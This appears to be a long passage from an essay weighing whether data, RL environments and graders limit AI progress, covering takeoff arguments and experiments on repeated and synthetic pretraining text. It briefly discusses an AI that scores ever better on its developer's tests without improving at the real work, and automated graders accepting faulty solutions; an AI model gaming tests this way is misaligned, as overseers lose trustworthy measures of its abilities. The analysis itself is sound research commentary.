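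In some fields the grading alone costs more than all of this. Kourabi and Patel note that a single biology experiment can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars and take hours. If a model proposes 64 experiments and each costs $500 to run in a laboratory, one round of training on that task costs $32,000 before any computing. Periodic Labs, a startup that wants to train an AI scientist, is building a large laboratory to produce experimental results for this purpose. Reward is the scarce input in such fields because the model can propose experiments far faster than anyone can run them.

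### Whether better environments would cause a jump

Some people argued that developers had been scaling up RL on poor environments because they couldn't get good ones quickly enough, and predicted that capabilities would jump once they could.

Greenblatt wrote the 2025 post to reject that prediction. Greenblatt argues that better environments had probably already driven a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so extending the trend from those years already assumes further improvements of the same kind. Greenblatt sees the trend as the sum of many advances, each of which looks enormous to the people working on it, and progress would slow without a steady supply of them. A company that moves staff onto environments also takes them off other work that was probably almost as useful. Greenblatt counts perhaps two advances in about 20 years that clearly broke the trend: deep learning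 at a substantial scale, beginning with AlexNet, and perhaps the scaling up of pretraining that began with GPT-1.

OpenAI's record gives this some support. According to Kourabi and Patel, the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months all its gains came from later stages of training and from more RL compute. This suggests RL was already contributing a great deal, but it's unclear how much came from better tasks and how much from more compute, and Kourabi and Patel themselves emphasise compute. They also believe that bought environments played a huge part in the improvement of two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6, though this is a judgement with no experiment behind it.

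Greenblatt's objection refutes the forecast of a jump much more clearly than it refutes the claim that reward design is scarce. Greenblatt expects better environments to drive a substantial part of progress over the following year or two, though probably not the largest part. An input can stay scarce for years while its supply grows steadily, and we would then expect steady progress. A burst of fast progress would not settle whether reward design is the scarce input either, because developers have also been adding compute and improving pretraining.

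### Why a small share of the budget proves little

Barber and Denain say that developers spend far more on compute than on environments, and the figures for 2026 suggest the same. If good environments were so valuable, one might expect developers to spend a large part of their money on them.

Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of the year, according to the research firm Sacra. The $1 billion it had reportedly discussed spending on environments over a year is about 5% of that. Its compute spending has been rising, and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, $1 billion would be about 2.5% of a year's bill. These shares are rough, because the compute bill includes serving customers and the $1 billion was only a plan. OpenAI plans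 to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds 111 billion to its cash burn forecast*.

Spending on environments is harder to estimate. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. That figure includes some spending on environments, but the reports don't list it separately.

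A simple model shows why such shares say little about scarcity. Suppose the gain from a training programme follows this formula, chosen only for illustration:

gain = compute^0.9 × environments^0.1

A developer with $20 billion does best to spend $18 billion on compute and $2 billion on environments. At that split, another dollar on either adds the same amount. If the developer can find only $0.5 billion worth of sound environments at current prices, it spends the other $19.5 billion on compute. Environments are then only 2.5% of the budget because they are scarce, and one more dollar's worth would add 4.3 times as much as one more dollar of compute.

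If the exponents were 0.975 and 0.025, however, the same spending would be optimal. Nothing would be scarce in that case, and environments would matter less. An outsider who sees only the budget can't tell these two developers apart.

The difference is whether a developer could spend more and get its money's worth. Greenblatt expects spending on environments to be about a tenth of spending on RL compute, because an established industry can keep supplying more compute, while production of good environments is hard to expand quickly. The founder who could sell more tasks but can't make them well enough describes the same problem from the seller's side. Extra money might only buy more poor environments, such as buggy websites.

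The supply of environments is growing. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies selling them, most with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Dina (2026) reports in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* that insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have backed one such company. Anthropic is often a new vendor's first customer, and Kourabi and Patel think it wants many suppliers to compete so that prices fall. That may well work for website copies, which programmers can build to a known pattern, but it will be harder for tasks that need months of an expert's attention. Meanwhile, OpenAI expects its training bill to double to about $65 billion in 2027. To keep pace, vendors would have to double their output of sound tasks in a year and find twice as many people able to check them.

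## The case that real use sets the limit, and the case that no shortage will last

DePue and Mechanize both assume that a developer with enough money can pay experts to produce the missing input, either by recording their work or by building graders. Tom Reed, in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), argues that this won't be enough for most kinds of work, because much of what a model would need to learn from is created only when people use AI for real purposes. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's essay on data bottlenecks, thinks no data shortage will last, because AI systems will take over AI research and find ways to learn from far less data.

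Davidson and Reed are arguing about the same forecast. If AI could do the work of AI researchers, each generation of models could build a better one, and progress might speed up enormously without more chips. Davidson calls this a software intelligence explosion. In the best-known scenarios, it produces AI that outperforms people at every kind of thinking within about a year. Reed doubts that the gains would spread beyond AI research that quickly.

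### Practice, records and preferences

Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it. Reed predicts that an AI system improving itself inside a data centre would score better and better on its developer's tests without improving nearly as much at the work those tests are meant to measure.

Reed thinks models get good at what they have practised and not much else, and that this is why a model can outscore law graduates on the bar exam and still be far from able to practise law. Mechanize has described its engineers spending a week on an environment that fixes a single observed failure, which Reed takes as a sign that RL adds skills one at a time. How far trained skills carry over to other tasks is an empirical question, and a description of one company's work can't settle it.

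Reed shares DePue's view that most jobs leave no record a model could practise on, and adds that description and advice are a poor substitute. Reed gives the example of the card game Dominion, where Claude writes convincing strategy advice but isn't a great player. Claude's training rewarded advice that looks good, and Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games.

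To show how much the records matter, Reed guesses that without the internet, AI coding would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour to get this far. At $50 an hour, 10 billion hours would cost $500 billion, about 70 times what DePue thinks developers pay data vendors in a year. Reed thinks most occupations are now in the position coding would have been in without the internet.

Reed and DePue disagree over whether a developer could fill the gap without putting its models to work, for example by simulating the missing jobs. One of Reed's two objections to simulation is that automated researchers couldn't tell whether a new model was better at a job they had never observed. Reed says this problem arises even in software, where human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real bugs from public code. But finding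 that out took only a sample of maintainers, which is far cheaper than deploying a model across the economy. The example is better evidence that graders need checking against human judgement than against a market.

The other, more original objection is that a simulator can contain only what its builders know or can work out, and some facts about what people want don't exist until those people face a choice. Reed takes this from the economist Friedrich Hayek, though a footnote credits Ludwig von Mises with making the point earlier. For example, nobody can look up how many customers will pay for a product they haven't been offered. Even an extremely intelligent simulator would have to guess, and a model trained on those guesses would learn to please the simulator's imagined customers rather than real ones.

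Reed concludes that progress outside coding will depend on slow and expensive deployment. There are exceptions, because AI developers are their own customers for code and for some legal, marketing and communications work, so they can collect evidence in-house. A developer could also set up factories and have its own workers wear cameras, which Reed counts as another way of getting involved in the real economy. Counting this makes the thesis easier to defend but less interesting, because the thesis is then only that AI needs contact with real work from some source, which Davidson also accepts.

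### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel also expects deployment to drive progress, but for a different reason. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel recalls a dinner with a biologist whose work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher at the table replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for this. Patel argues that no laboratory wants to build a training pipeline for the way it prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task. Human workers are valuable because they don't need a custom training pipeline for each task. A job may involve a hundred such judgements a day, and they differ between workplaces, so a developer can't teach them all in advance.

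Patel thinks the missing ability is continual learning, in which a model keeps improving from experience after its release. Current models mostly carry written notes from one session to the next. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* compares this to a queue of students who have never touched a saxophone. Each tries to play, then writes notes for the next. However long the queue, no set of notes will let a beginner play well on the first attempt.

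The newsletter Interconnects disagrees, and expects models that can process much more text at once, and retrieve the right parts of it, to be indistinguishable from models that learn continually. The saxophone example suits Patel's argument because playing the instrument is a physical skill. But much of what a new employee learns, such as which customers pay late and who has to approve an invoice, can be written down. The macrophage example is harder for the newsletter to answer, because the biologist may not be able to put the difference into words.

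If continual learning does work, Patel expects a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which copies of a model would work in thousands of different jobs and the developer would combine what they had learned into one system. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June. Patel thinks that with continual learning, keeping a model private for that long would lose four months of experience.

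Patel's essays differ on how much an early lead would matter. In the December 2025 post, Patel expects diminishing returns, because the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot while the millionth would probably see little that the others had missed. Patel also doubts there that any developer would pull far ahead. In the 2026 essay, Patel expects the returns to being ahead to grow, as the best model attracts the most demanding work and learns from it. Both could be right if returns fall within each occupation but the leader keeps entering new occupations sooner. Falling returns would also mean that a developer needs a certain amount of experience in every job, beyond which more users doing the same job would add little.

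Robotics illustrates how Patel and Reed differ. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, so the hardware is evidently good enough for a lot of useful work. Yet AI systems still can't do complex, open-ended tasks after training on millions of hours of demonstrations, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*. Patel blames the learning method, whereas Reed's argument is mainly about missing records. Patel's diagnosis is much easier to reconcile with Davidson's view, since a better learning method would remove most of the problem Patel describes.

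### Why Davidson expects the shortage to pass

Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, and calls this close to a million-fold difference. For the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek reports, the difference is about 165,000-fold. Patel also calculates from a well-known scaling law that bigger models wouldn't close the gap, because even an infinitely large one would still need about a tenth as much data to reach the same performance.

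Davidson agrees that today's models learn very inefficiently and doesn't expect developers to automate the economy with them. The essay describes three phases. In the first, developers continue their current approach until AI matches people at AI research. In the second, automated researchers rapidly improve the software while the supply of chips stays roughly fixed. In the third, AI learns the other jobs in the economy.

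The middle phase starts when a company would make about as much research progress with only its AIs as with only its human staff. Davidson guesses that the AIs and staff together might do ten times as much thinking as before. If thinking and compute contribute equally to progress, software would improve about three times as fast (10^0.5).

Davidson thinks this phase needs little outside data, because AI research is the one workplace that an AI developer can observe completely. When a model is bad at some part of the research, its developer can study the failure and build demonstrations or graders to fix it. The data also does not have to keep growing, because the improvement Davidson expects is in getting the same performance from less compute and data, and researchers can reuse one dataset in many experiments.

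Automated researchers would then look for a method that learns as efficiently as people do. They might find a better training algorithm, though Davidson isn't sure that this alone would be enough. They might also improve how models learn from material in their context, have models generate practice data from a few real examples, or abandon the current approach altogether. People show that such efficient learning is possible, but that doesn't mean anyone will find the method within a year. Having several routes and strong incentives makes success more likely, but is little help in predicting how long it will take.

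Patel finds the plan implausible because systems without a child's ability to learn would have to solve a problem that human researchers have failed to solve for decades. One commenter on the 2025 post replied that the systems need only speed up ordinary research. If five to fifteen years of work remained, for instance, they might do it in one to three. The reply is fair, since a researcher can run experiments on an ability without having it. But it assumes that the remaining work is mostly coding and analysing results, and doesn't depend mainly on the kind of judgement that researchers acquire through long experience.

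### The two slowdowns Davidson accepts

If better data drove much of the recent progress, as Millidge argues, that progress drew on what people already knew. For example, developers paid former bankers to build financial models and turned existing software into environments. Davidson calls the best data they can get this way the "human-quality ceiling". Above it, there is no better expert to copy, so an AI would have to produce the improved examples itself. It might do this by thinking about a problem for a very long time and then training its successor to reach the same answer quickly, which takes a lot of compute.

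Davidson expects it to work because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. Experts already build tasks they couldn't do themselves. But the argument then depends on graders, the input Mechanize considers scarce. The argument is convincing for mathematics but much less so for running a company, where judging a strategy may require as much skill as devising it and may take several years longer.

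The other slowdown concerns newly invented techniques. Models learned about the transformer from millions of tutorials, forum answers and code examples, not just the original paper. If an AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist yet. The AI could then fall behind human researchers on its own inventions, even if it matches them on existing methods. A few AI-written papers wouldn't fix this while models still need huge numbers of examples. The AI would have to generate a large and varied collection of worked examples, and models often learn less from synthetic text than from human text. Davidson calls this burden the "paradigm tax".

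Davidson gives an example of why neither problem stops the acceleration. Suppose that AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. A bottleneck might stretch those periods to six months and one and a half. Everything takes 50% longer, but the later step is still four times as fast as the earlier one. More generally, let each step take a fraction q of the time of the step before, and let a bottleneck multiply every step by k:

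without the bottleneck: T, qT, q²T, …
with the bottleneck: kT, kqT, kq²T, …

The ratio between neighbouring steps is q in both rows. Davidson would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the whole explosion.

The algebra is sound, but it assumes that k stays the same. If the handicap grows by a factor h at each step, the ratio becomes hq, and progress accelerates only while hq is below 1. In Davidson's example q is a quarter, so the handicap would have to quadruple at every step to cancel the acceleration. If q were 0.8, growth of 25% per step would be enough.

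It seems reasonable to assume that the handicap from the paradigm tax will stay steady or fall, because every new technique starts without a literature, and AI will need less of one as it learns more efficiently. The same assumption is more doubtful for the human-quality ceiling. Davidson argues, correctly, that expert data is equally absent at every step above the ceiling, but experts can also help to check work slightly better than their own, and that help may run out further up. In Davidson's favour, developers have been getting closer to the ceiling for years in several fields, and if progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small. On one way of modelling it, the trend already includes the growing difficulty, and passing the ceiling would remove a drag on progress.

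Davidson is confident only about data. The MIT FutureTech study found that some methods help only in larger training runs, and the supply of compute would barely grow during a software explosion. Davidson thinks this could well prevent the acceleration, but classes it as a compute shortage. The plan also doesn't remove the shortage of task coverage that, according to the essay, could delay automated AI research, because a developer that is short of good tasks today can't rely on automated researchers it doesn't yet have.

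### Efficient learning when no data exists

Like DePue, Reed argues that sample efficiency won't be enough, because even an efficient learner needs examples, and most tasks have none. Davidson agrees that AI "still needs real-world data to learn real-world tasks", but expects companies to gather it within months.

Suppose a profession can produce 1,000 usable records a year. A learner that needs a million records would take 1,000 years, and one that needs 100 would take about five weeks. Neither can start until someone begins collecting the records. Reed's point about zero data is therefore correct, but it only concerns when learning can start. Whether real use is a serious bottleneck or a short delay depends on how long the learning takes.

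How much data counts as relevant also depends on the learner. Reed remarks that there is no GitHub for closing a Series B, a startup's second major round of funding. Yet founders close their first one using general advice and experience of other negotiations. They can learn from commentary in a way that current models apparently can't. A more efficient learner might get more from the same commentary, and some of the material Reed dismisses as mere description would then become useful.

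Sample efficiency helps least when outcomes are slow or rare. The commenter who defended automated research to Patel conceded that an AI company can't learn to win wars by sending a thousand copies of its model into a thousand wars. Testing whether a drug slows ageing could take decades, however good the scientist is. But people face these limits too. Generals have few wars to learn from, so the scarcity of practice is no reason to expect AI to stay below human level.

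The same goes for unrevealed preferences. Even a brilliant founder has to put the product in front of customers, though skill reduces the number of failed launches. Reed's argument shows that deployment produces information that no simulation can, but not that an AI would be worse than a person at acting on it. That information could still matter a great deal to developers commercially, because a company with customers learns facts that its rivals can't work out.

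### Whether learning methods carry over

Davidson's plan also requires that a method found on digital tasks work elsewhere. The essay argues that people who doubt this because models trained on one thing are notoriously bad at others are confusing the trained network with the method that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's method can train a network for either game. The transformer was designed for text and now also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for life on the savanna, but people can also use it to learn string theory.

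The distinction is right, and it answers the weakest version of the objection, but the examples are less helpful than they seem. AlphaZero needed exact rules, unlimited games and a clear winner, and its method transferred between games that had all of these. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's comparison with self-driving cars. The cars improved through a similar loop of acting and learning, but took decades where AlphaZero took hours, because safety and practical considerations limited the speed of each round.

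The transformer example shows that one design can work in many fields when each field supplies a vast dataset. Davidson's argument depends on efficient learning carrying over between fields, and the transformer doesn't learn efficiently in any of them. Patel's robotics example is consistent with this, since the design transferred to robotics but millions of hours of demonstrations still weren't enough.

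Human beings are the best example, because people learn unfamiliar things from little data. Davidson adds that AI companies can deliberately aim for transfer, which evolution never did. But people built modern jobs around what people can learn, so people's ability to learn office work isn't an independent test.

More direct evidence comes from experiments in which a machine searches for a learning method and researchers test the result on other tasks. Google DeepMind had a system discover an RL rule by training agents on 57 Atari games, then tested the rule on two collections of games that were not used to discover it. The company reports that the discovered rules beat or rivalled the best existing methods across its benchmarks.

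The training problems may not have to resemble anything real. *GREMLIN* (2026) trained a rule on sixteen randomly generated environments instead of games that people had designed, and the trained rule beat its untrained version on all 26 test games. Beating an untrained version is a weak test, but artificial problems evidently give some signal. This bears on one of Reed's objections, that automated researchers couldn't compare learning algorithms without a real and varied set of problems.

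Other attempts show that transfer isn't automatic. A learned optimiser is a machine-discovered rule for adjusting a model's weights during training. *Celo2* (2026) reports that an earlier one, VeLO, was trained with about ten times the compute used to train GPT-3, yet failed on models with more than 600 million weights. Through careful design, the paper's own optimiser worked on a model of 1.3 billion weights, a million times larger than its training tasks, after 4.5 hours of training on a graphics chip.

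In the experiment closest to Davidson's scenario, language models wrote the algorithms. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, gave AI agents research problems and hid some of the datasets until the agents had finished. None of the three models did better overall than standard human-written code. The models did relatively worse on the hidden datasets, which suggests that they had fitted their algorithms too closely to the data they could see. All three were open models from 2025, so their absolute scores are weak evidence about current systems.

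Goldie and colleagues then tuned one agent's instructions, using either a single research problem 30 times or 30 different problems. They rated the results with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. On new problems in familiar research fields, using 30 different problems raised the rating from 965 to 1,067. In fields left out of the tuning, it raised the rating from 983 to 1,024, and the error ranges overlapped. By the usual Elo formula, the agent tuned on different problems would win about 64% of comparisons in familiar fields and 56% in unfamiliar ones. Variety helped, as Davidson's plan requires, but it helped less in new fields.

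In one test from *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025), algorithms proposed by a language model did worst on familiar tasks and best on unfamiliar ones. The paper describes this as unsurprising because the proposals stayed close to PPO, a standard algorithm designed by people. That similarity made them transfer well, but Davidson's scenario calls for a method that transfers well and also radically improves on anything people have designed, which is harder to find.

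All of these experiments moved a method from one scored task to another. They give Davidson's claim reasonable support for scored tasks. None tried a method on work where nobody knew how to measure success, which is where Reed expects trouble.

### What would count against each view

Davidson proposes developing a learning method on maths and coding, then testing whether a model can also use it to learn World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and awkward government IT systems. If it can, Davidson thinks real-world work is only one further step. The weakness of this test is that all the digital tasks have a grader, which many jobs lack. In a better test, the model would learn an accounts department's work without a grader, by watching and being corrected as a trainee is. Months later, the department's managers would judge whether they would rather have had a person.

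Reed's view would be hard to defend if a model did a job outside coding at expert level, judged by real results such as contracts won, even though its developer had no records of that work and had never deployed a model in it. Higher benchmark scores wouldn't count against it, because Reed predicts those anyway.

Davidson's argument would be weaker if automated researchers kept finding methods that needed a hundredth of the data on digital tasks, but real jobs still required about as many examples as before. It would also be weaker if each improvement took longer than the last even though AI was doing most of the research and compute was still growing.

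The timing is the hardest part to test. Reed told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, the first attempt to learn from the recordings would fail after months of collection, and that such delays would stretch the takeoff by several years. Davidson guesses that AI could learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the software explosion. If it took three years, that could roughly fit both predictions.

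## How far compute and synthetic text can replace new human text

The compute spent on pretraining grows about fourfold a year and web text about 3%, according to estimates cited in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). People who expect a data shortage think this gap will hold models back. Those who expect no lasting shortage think developers can use the extra compute to get more out of existing text, either by training on it repeatedly or by having models write more. Researchers have measured how well both methods work, though mostly on very small models.

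### Training on the same text again

The usual measure is loss on held-out text, which is how badly a model predicts text that was not in its training set. On its first pass through a collection, a model learns patterns that hold across many documents, and on its second it learns much of what it missed. After many passes, most of what is left to learn is specific to those documents, such as their exact wording. Learning these details doesn't help the model predict new text and eventually makes those predictions worse, which is called overfitting.

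Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out how quickly repeats lose their value. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion weights made four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model of the same size that saw 178 billion different tokens once. The team summarised its results in a formula:

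D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

loss = E + A/N′^α + B/D′^β

U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. D′ is the fresh-data equivalent, the number of new tokens that would have been as useful. R* sets how fast repeats lose value, and the team estimated it at 15.4. N′ is the number of weights, reduced if the model is too big for its text. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited text and model size, because language can't be predicted perfectly. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the experiments.

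Suppose a developer has 100 billion distinct tokens and makes four passes over them, so that R is 3. Then e^(−3/15.4) is 0.823, and 15.4 × (1 − 0.823) is about 2.73, so the three repeated passes are equivalent to about 273 billion fresh tokens. Training on 400 billion tokens in this way is therefore equivalent to training on about 373 billion fresh ones, so very little is lost by repeating them. Sixteen passes are equivalent to about 1.06 trillion fresh tokens, but the sixteenth adds only 39% as much as a fresh pass would. The total never exceeds 1.64 trillion, however many passes the developer makes.

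A known flaw in the formula is that repeats can become useless but never harmful. Muennighoff and colleagues left out many of the runs in which extra passes made the model worse. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) counts repeats as fully useful and adds a separate penalty for overfitting. In its simplest version, the penalty is proportional to R × N/U, so it doubles if the model is twice as large or there is half as much distinct text.

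Lovelace and colleagues tested the two formulas on 500 million distinct tokens with a fixed compute budget. The 2023 formula gave a model of 950 million weights and seven passes over the data, while the new one gave 2.2 billion weights and three passes. The larger model did better, with a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 17.7 against 19.3.

### Spending compute to save text

Overfitting depends a good deal on how a developer trains the model. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a weight stays large only if the training text keeps increasing it. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text and found that the largest ones needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. With that change, a single model of 1.4 billion weights did as well as the ordinary recipe would have done with 2.09 times as much text. Lovelace and colleagues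 also found that strong weight decay cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%.

Kim and colleagues then tried ensembling, which means training several models from different random starting points and averaging their predictions. One explanation they cite for why this helps is that each model learns only some of the useful patterns in the text, so several models cover more of them. An ensemble of five 1.4-billion-weight models performed as well as the ordinary recipe would with 3.75 times as much text. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 times is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models. The ordinary recipe already repeated the text a well-chosen number of times, so these gains are in addition to those from repetition.

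An ensemble of five takes a lot of compute to run, but a developer can distil it into one smaller model by training on a mixture of the ensemble's output and the original text. Kim and colleagues distilled eight models of 300 million weights into one model of that size, which kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. They also distilled a single model into a fresh copy of itself, and the copy performed better than the original. Distillation added no new information about the world, so the first model must have left some of the information in the 200 million tokens unused.

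In a more practical test, they further trained an existing 3-billion-weight model on 4 billion tokens of maths text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three maths benchmarks, whereas one model trained on the full collection of 73 billion tokens got 39.2%. The comparison somewhat favours the ensemble, because the 73-billion-token run used its original settings. Changing only the batch size, the amount of text in each update, had raised the score of the 4-billion-token run from 30.6% to 34.5%.

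Other refinements bring smaller gains. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, also trained models to predict the next token with some of the preceding tokens hidden at random, which makes it harder to rely on memorised passages. They estimate that adding this to strong weight decay helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text.

It is unclear how much of this saving would remain at the scale of a leading model. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are 165,000 times as many as the 200 million in the main experiments. Kim and colleagues repeated the work with up to 1.6 billion tokens and expect the saving to persist, but they tested only four dataset sizes. Compute is at least as much of a problem. A model with 1.4 billion weights is 140 times as large as the usual rule of 20 tokens per weight would suggest for 200 million tokens. Keeping that ratio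 at 33 trillion tokens would require about 230 trillion weights, and nobody trains models that large. The largest savings therefore require far more compute relative to text than is available now.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, give a more pessimistic account. They kept the form of the 2023 formula but let R* vary with the number of weights N and distinct tokens D:

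R* = K × (D/N)^ρ × N^σ

The estimated exponents for repetition are ρ = −0.42 and σ = −0.41. For a model with 600 million weights and 12 billion tokens of distinct text, R*, the most that repetition can add as a multiple of the distinct text, is about 4. Unlimited repetition therefore makes the text worth at most five times as much as reading it once, compared with 16.4 times under the 2023 formula. Because the two exponents are nearly equal, model size (N) almost cancels out, and R* falls by a factor of about 2.6 with every tenfold increase in text. At 33 trillion tokens, R* would be roughly 0.15, so unlimited repetition would add only 15%.

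That last number comes from extrapolating the formula to 1,100 times more text than the experiments used, so it could easily be wrong. Even the direction is somewhat uncertain. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) describes another recent experiment, in which the best amount of repetition was slightly higher for larger models when the text grew in proportion to the model.

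Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, take prices into account, though they don't estimate a saving. Their formula has separate terms for a model that is too small, a training run that is too short and a text collection that is too small for the model. They checked it against their own experiments and five published sets of language-model experiments. As text gets more expensive, it becomes better to buy less of it and make more passes over it. A developer would therefore start substituting compute for text well before the text ran out.

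Bryant and Liu's formula also implies that, with a fixed amount of text, making a model larger eventually makes it worse, even with unlimited compute. But Kim and colleagues saw steady improvement up to 1.4 billion weights, probably because they retuned weight decay for every model size, whereas Bryant and Liu assume the same training recipe for all sizes.

### Text written by models

A developer can also have a model produce new training text. The most common method is to have the model rewrite a web page as, for example, an encyclopaedia article or a list of questions and answers, so most of the facts come from the page. A second method gives the model only a topic and has it write something like a textbook chapter, so the facts come from the model. In a third method, a model writes problems with many attempted solutions, and the developer keeps only the solutions that a program confirms.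 If 30 attempts in 100 are correct, the next model trains on those 30, which are better than what the first model typically produced. The check adds information that the first model lacked, but this method works only where a program can check the solutions.

*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) measured how far rewriting stretches a fixed collection of 200 million tokens. With 32 rewrites of each page, a model of 300 million weights did as well as it would have with 1.48 times as much human text, and more rewrites would probably have added little. Joining all the rewrites of a page into one long document raised this multiple to 1.64. Splitting each page into pieces and inserting explanations of how one piece leads to the next raised it to 1.80. These gains added to those from ensembling.

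But the model that rewrote the text was one of Meta's Llama 3.1 models. The Llama 3 models trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as much text as the small model had. Some of the benefit may have come from the larger model's knowledge. The team argues that this doesn't explain all of it, but a leading developer couldn't get any benefit that did come that way, because it has no better-informed model to do the rewriting.

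Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, avoided this problem by using no outside model. They found pairs of related documents in a fixed collection, such as a paper and the code that implements it, trained a model to write one from the other, and then used it to generate new documents. In their largest experiment, a model with 3 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens in total, derived from only 50 billion distinct human tokens. It did better than a model that made 20 passes over the same 50 billion, and achieved a significant part of the improvement that 20 times as much human text would have brought. This is the strongest evidence that training on text generated from a collection can teach a model something that repeating the collection does not.

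Researchers disagree about how this benefit changes as models grow. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the best share of such text rose from about 12.5% for a 3-billion-weight model to 25% for one twice as large. Qin and colleagues found that paraphrases helped small models most, and their formula implies that paraphrasing would not help models with 7 billion weights or more. The results may differ because a paraphrase restates one page, while Yang and colleagues' documents draw on connections between pages.

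Some synthetic data isn't language at all. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) tested training a model on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, before human text. With equal total compute, this never beat training only on human text, even if that meant more passes over the same documents.

### When training on model output does harm

A model's output under-represents whatever is rare in its training text. If a fact would appear on average once in a sample of generated text, there is about a 37% chance that the sample leaves it out, and a new model trained only on that sample can't learn it. If that model then writes the training text for the next one, more rare facts disappear permanently. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called this process "model collapse" in 2023.

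Later theoretical work concluded that synthetic text could do harm after a single round of training, even at 1% of the training set. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion weights on up to 200 billion tokens. Rewritten web pages caused no such damage. At the larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same loss five to ten times as fast as models trained on ordinary pages alone. Generated textbooks, however, behaved somewhat as the theory predicted. Training on them alone gave clearly higher loss, although a one-third share eventually helped.

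The five-to-tenfold figure probably overstates what a leading developer would gain. The ordinary pages were unfiltered web text, so some of the benefit of rewriting came from cleaning them up, and developers already filter heavily. The experiments also covered only one round of training, so they don't rule out a slow decline over many generations of models.

Training on generated text is most dangerous when that text replaces human text, nobody checks it against anything outside the model, and the process repeats. Monotonous text is also a problem. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared several models that wrote maths problems. One followed its instructions perfectly, but over three-quarters of its outputs began with the same word. Another finished only 68% of its solutions, yet models trained on its more varied output performed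 better. Nobody had checked those solutions, so the experiment doesn't show how much better verified ones would have been.

### A comparison of human, synthetic and mixed text

Niklaus and colleagues also compared rewritten and human text directly. They rewrote well-filtered web pages in four formats, trained models of 1.2 billion weights on 21 billion tokens, and averaged the scores on 12 benchmarks. Models trained on human text scored 11.82 if the text came from the same filtered pages and 13.77 if it came from the best public collection the team tried.

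| Format of the rewritten text | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half human |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Mixtures beat purely synthetic text in every format, though for maths problems the difference is too small to mean much. Purely synthetic text mainly lacked the everyday common sense measured by tests such as HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description. Gains were largest in reading comprehension. With the best rewriter, the table format raised the score on one reading test by 18.7 points, which alone adds about 1.6 points to the average. Niklaus and colleagues warn that text rewritten as questions and answers partly just resembles the tests.

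This may explain why they found the best synthetic share to be 60% to 80%, while Kang and colleagues found about 30%. Kang and colleagues measured how well models predicted human writing, and training on tables and exercises prepares a model poorly for that.

Rewriting low-quality web pages could increase the supply of usable text. Niklaus and colleagues rewrote pages that a quality filter had rated poorly and used them for half of the training text. The resulting model scored 12.99, better than the 11.82 scored by a model trained on high-quality pages alone. Villalobos and colleagues had assumed that developers would discard 60% to 90% of the web. If rewriting made another fifth of the web usable, the stock of distinct usable text would roughly double.

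### How far the stock stretches

The experiments differ greatly in how close they come to the 33 trillion tokens of a current leading model:

| Source | Weights | Distinct tokens | Main result | 33 trillion tokens is larger than the biggest collection by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | up to 8.7 billion | up to 178 billion | four passes worth 3.7 | 185 times |
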